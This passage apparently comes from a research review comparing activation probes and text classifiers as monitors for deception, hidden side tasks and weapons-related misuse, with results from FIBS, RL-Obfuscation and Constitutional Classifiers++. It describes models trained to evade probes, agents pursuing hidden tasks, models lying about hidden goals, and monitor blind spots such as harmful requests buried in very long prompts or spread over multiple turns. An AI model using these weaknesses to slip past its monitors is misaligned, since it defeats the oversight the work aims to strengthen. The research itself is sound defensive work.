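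*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that monitors scoring single tokens were more vulnerable than those pooling information across a whole reply. Developers can choose how a monitor combines tokens whatever its target, so this result also supports the "wrong variable" view.

No study appears to have put the same pressure on probes for abstract and concrete concepts after matching their baseline accuracy. Such a study would train a deception probe and, for example, a probe for Finnish text on the same model, with equal separation between positive and negative examples. It would then train copies of the model against each probe while rewarding the monitored behaviour equally, and train other copies without the penalty to measure drift. It would compare how much separation each probe lost beyond that drift, at the same drop in task performance. Testing new probes afterwards would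 show whether each concept's representation had moved or disappeared.

None of the existing studies can replace this experiment. Cundy and Gleave studied only deception, as did Taufeeque and colleagues, so neither study has a concrete target for comparison. Libon and colleagues trained against harmfulness and dishonesty, which are both abstract, and used different models for each. Fel and colleagues' most concrete target was a background in photographs, which a language model does not process in the same way as a lie. Duan tested several targets in the same language models, but their starting accuracies differed and the updates did not train the models to lower the targets' scores.

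Matching the probes on accuracy would not be enough if they had different weaknesses. Two monitors can start with the same separation but lose very different amounts of it, depending on whether their signals share a cause, as in the example of the sixteen features. The experiment would therefore need several abstract and several concrete concepts, with several independently trained probes for each, before a difference between deception and Finnish could be attributed to abstraction.

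## Broad and narrow targets in monitors that have been built

A developer who wants to catch deception can train one probe for the whole concept or several for particular kinds, such as bluffing or concealing a fact. Researchers have built monitors for both broad and narrow targets, but no one has run the matched experiment on evasion. The existing results indicate how far good design can make up for the difficulty of an abstract target, though most measure accuracy on unfamiliar data rather than resistance to evasion. A narrow target can still be abstract. Bluffing, for example, is a narrower concept than deception, but no particular word identifies it.

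### Matching probes to kinds of deception

The case for narrow targets comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which compares a standard deception probe on Gemma 2 9B with its own sixteen probes for particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and dishonesty under pressure. The standard probe used a general pair of honest and deceptive prompts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

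The table gives the AUROC on five of the ten test sets and the average for all ten. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to say things they believe to be false.

| Test set | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Doubling down (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
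| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Targeting made almost no difference in the convincing game, where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie. It helped most on known facts, where the standard probe did worse than guessing and the probe for dishonesty under pressure worked best. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to leave out damaging facts, and it answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer, but the probe for overt lies did not.

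Picking the best probe for each test set after seeing the results inflates these gains, so the researchers also split each test set in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. On artificial examples of a known kind of deception, the probe for that kind beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases. Narrow targets therefore help, but probably by less than the table suggests if a developer has to predict which kind of deception will occur.

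Labelled examples helped much more than a well-chosen description. Probes trained on labelled replies from the test set itself had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Surface cues may explain some of this result, but the activations evidently contained far more usable information than the other probes picked up. All sixteen targets are abstract, so the gains from matching show the value of covering the right cases rather than of choosing concrete features.

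### Broad targets with varied data

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose a very broad target: any conversation in which a model's output could have serious consequences, from medical advice to threats of violence. They had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write messages about them in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded ambiguous messages and messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label from telltale words such as "minor".

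The probes, which read one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text. Adding 32 labelled examples from a new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. The artificial data still helped when 256 real examples were available.

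This is good evidence that a probe can cover a broad concept, but the result may not hold for deception. High stakes often show in the wording, such as words for money, illness or weapons. The probe flagged a harmless question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it once the researchers removed "emergency". McKenzie and colleagues also excluded ambiguous cases from the test collections, so a monitor in use would face harder cases.

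*Telling FIBS* applies the same strategy to a target that depends less on wording. It narrows the definition of deception to statements the model believes are false, which excludes misleading truths, but trains on a very broad range of such lies. Its training collection, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and the researchers estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the answer "Yes" or "No". "No" is a lie if the earlier reply was honest, and "Yes" is a lie if it was deceptive. When all four combinations are equally common, a probe can't predict the label from the earlier reply or the final word alone. It needs a signal that combines the two, so it can't use some of the surface cues that earlier deception probes relied on.

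The researchers tested the probes on AI agents in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the agent had instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's task. Steps before the agent began the hidden task counted as negatives, so a probe that only detected the instructions would have raised false alarms on those steps.

After each step, the researchers asked the agent about its conduct and had the probe score two prepared answers, "Yes" and "No". The monitor used the difference between the two scores, which stays the same if something about the transcript, such as an alarming tone, raises both scores by the same amount.

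The table compares one of these probes on BashArena with Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

| Agent | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Haiku | Recall at 1% false positives, probe | Recall at 1% false positives, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

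On Qwen3.5-397B, the two monitors had nearly the same AUROC, but the probe caught twice as many steps at the strict threshold. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so a developer who had to set it in advance might not keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. Haiku declined to score a few steps, and the researchers gave each refusal the highest suspicion score, which increased its false alarms.

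Performance kept improving as the training data grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. Every smaller set drew equally on all 28 sources, so this result shows that more examples help but doesn't test whether more variety does. Kumar's result is better evidence for variety, because training on varied styles restored a failed probe's accuracy on styles absent from the training data.

Even with such broad training, a specific question helped. On BashArena, replacing "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" with "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, and by up to 0.12 for Kimi K3. On SHADE-Arena, where runs were shorter, the gain for these agents was at most 0.06. A developer can therefore train a probe on many kinds of falsehood and still direct it at one threat, if it knows what the threat is.

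### Narrow topics at Google and Anthropic

The companies' own misuse monitors have narrower targets. Kramár and colleagues built their probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic probe that detects conversations in which Claude gives harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

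A monitor for a narrow topic still has to make an abstract judgment about whether a request is harmful. For example, a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach uses the vocabulary of an attack but is a normal one for a student to ask. The Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless requests but 6.7% of harmless requests about security. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a text classifier did. Both probes had the most trouble with requests that matched harmful ones in topic and differed only in purpose or potential for harm.

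Gaps in the training data caused further errors. Of the roughly 3,200 examples used to train the Gemini probes, only 41 were attacks spread over several conversation turns. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 26% of these multi-turn attacks in testing, compared with 9% of short, single-turn ones.

A narrow topic may be easier to cover with training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their available conversations and found that using more did not improve the probe, whereas the FIBS probes were still improving at 153,000 transcripts. This difference would be expected if deception takes more forms than weapons-related harm, but the models, probes and data sets also differed.

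Developers can also divide the concrete and abstract parts of a target between two monitors. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI's first-stage classifier only determines whether a conversation is about biology. A second stage, which uses more compute, examines the conversations flagged as biology. Many false alarms are acceptable from the concrete monitor because they only trigger another check.

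### How pooling changes what a probe catches

Evidence of an abstract target may be spread across a conversation or confined to a few tokens, and the best pooling rule depends on which is more common. McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from the plain mean and two weighted averages, while using only the last token did consistently poorly. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation.

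The plain mean failed on very long inputs to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues had trained all four probes in the table on short inputs only. For the long inputs, they hid short harmful requests in prompts full of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling rule | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
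| Learned weighted average (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Taking the maximum caught almost every harmful prompt, but it gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 900,000-token prompt would cross it about 59% of the time. A ten-token window is a compromise that reduces the effect of a single stray score but still lets a short passage stand out. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much.

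The Anthropic probe has to score a reply while Claude is still writing it, although the training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%, because the same tokens have both labels. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's error the weight

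w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

where z(t) is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions u, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, a position that scores −4 has only 0.25% of the weight when the only other position scores 2. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best.

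Pooling over many tokens may also make a monitor harder to evade. *RL-Obfuscation* found that monitors scoring single tokens were more vulnerable when models were trained to evade them.

### Several layers and larger probes

A developer who trains a probe on several layers does not need to find the one layer where an abstract concept is clearest. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the concatenated activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. About 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded against this probe, and every version that used fewer layers did worse.

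In the FIBS experiments, all the probes read six layers but combined the activations differently. The simplest averaged separate linear probes that each read a single token. The largest was a small transformer that compared activations across both tokens and layers. A third summarised how activations from the six layers varied together across the text. On SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3, the simplest design had an AUROC of 0.89 and the other two had 0.98. At 1% false positives, the simplest caught 16% of the agent's steps after it had begun the hidden task, while the other two caught 61% and 65%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, the order reversed, and the simplest caught 46% while the other two caught 30% and 29%. Extra capacity therefore does not guarantee a better monitor, even when the concept and training data are the same.

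Kramár and colleagues also provide a rare comparison of abstract and concrete targets under the same probe designs. On Gemma 2 9B, they compared an earlier study's logistic regression results with those of an attention probe that first passes the activations through a small neural network. The table gives the AUROCs for both probes.

| Target | Logistic regression | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|
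| Whether a description is short | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| News about technology | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| News about politics | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| News about entertainment | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Duties (deontology) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Justice | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Truthfulness | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The average rises from 0.97 to 0.99 for the first four targets, which are fairly concrete, and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the five abstract ones, so the gap between the groups shrinks by more than half. Most of this comes from commonsense morality. The training and test examples also came from the same collections, where surface cues help most. Still, part of the apparent difficulty of abstract concepts seems to come from using probes that are too simple.

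### A second monitor that reads text

Adding a monitor that reads text helps most when its mistakes differ from the probe's, just as extra features help most when their noise is independent. If the probe and the text monitor each catch 37% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, averaging their scores raises this to 69% when their errors are independent, but only to 49% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

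Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two text classifiers, all trained on similar data. The probe's scores matched a text classifier's scores less closely than the two text classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The probe evidently used information that the text classifiers did not.

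To save money, developers usually run the probe on everything and send only some cases to the text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases whose probe scores were closest to the middle and averaged the two monitors' scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the text monitor, sending 40% of cases worked as well as running that model on all of them. But no combination beat their best text monitor.

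Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify the clear cases and sent the other 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, on a measure that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The error bars were wide, so the cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain.

The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used only text classifiers and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the newer system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The table compares the newer system with three text-only systems that Cunningham and colleagues also tested. A serious breach is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden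 questions.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious breaches in human testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

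The system with the probe cost about an eighth as much as the next cheapest, though it refused slightly more requests. It also had the lowest breach rate, but there were too few breaches to show that the probe made the system safer. If the true rate were still 5 in 569,000, testers would find one breach or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time.

Text alone is enough to detect a concrete feature such as Finnish, but some abstract targets leave nothing for a text monitor to detect. In one test in *Telling FIBS*, two fine-tuned models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.91. Comparing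 how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied worked about as well.
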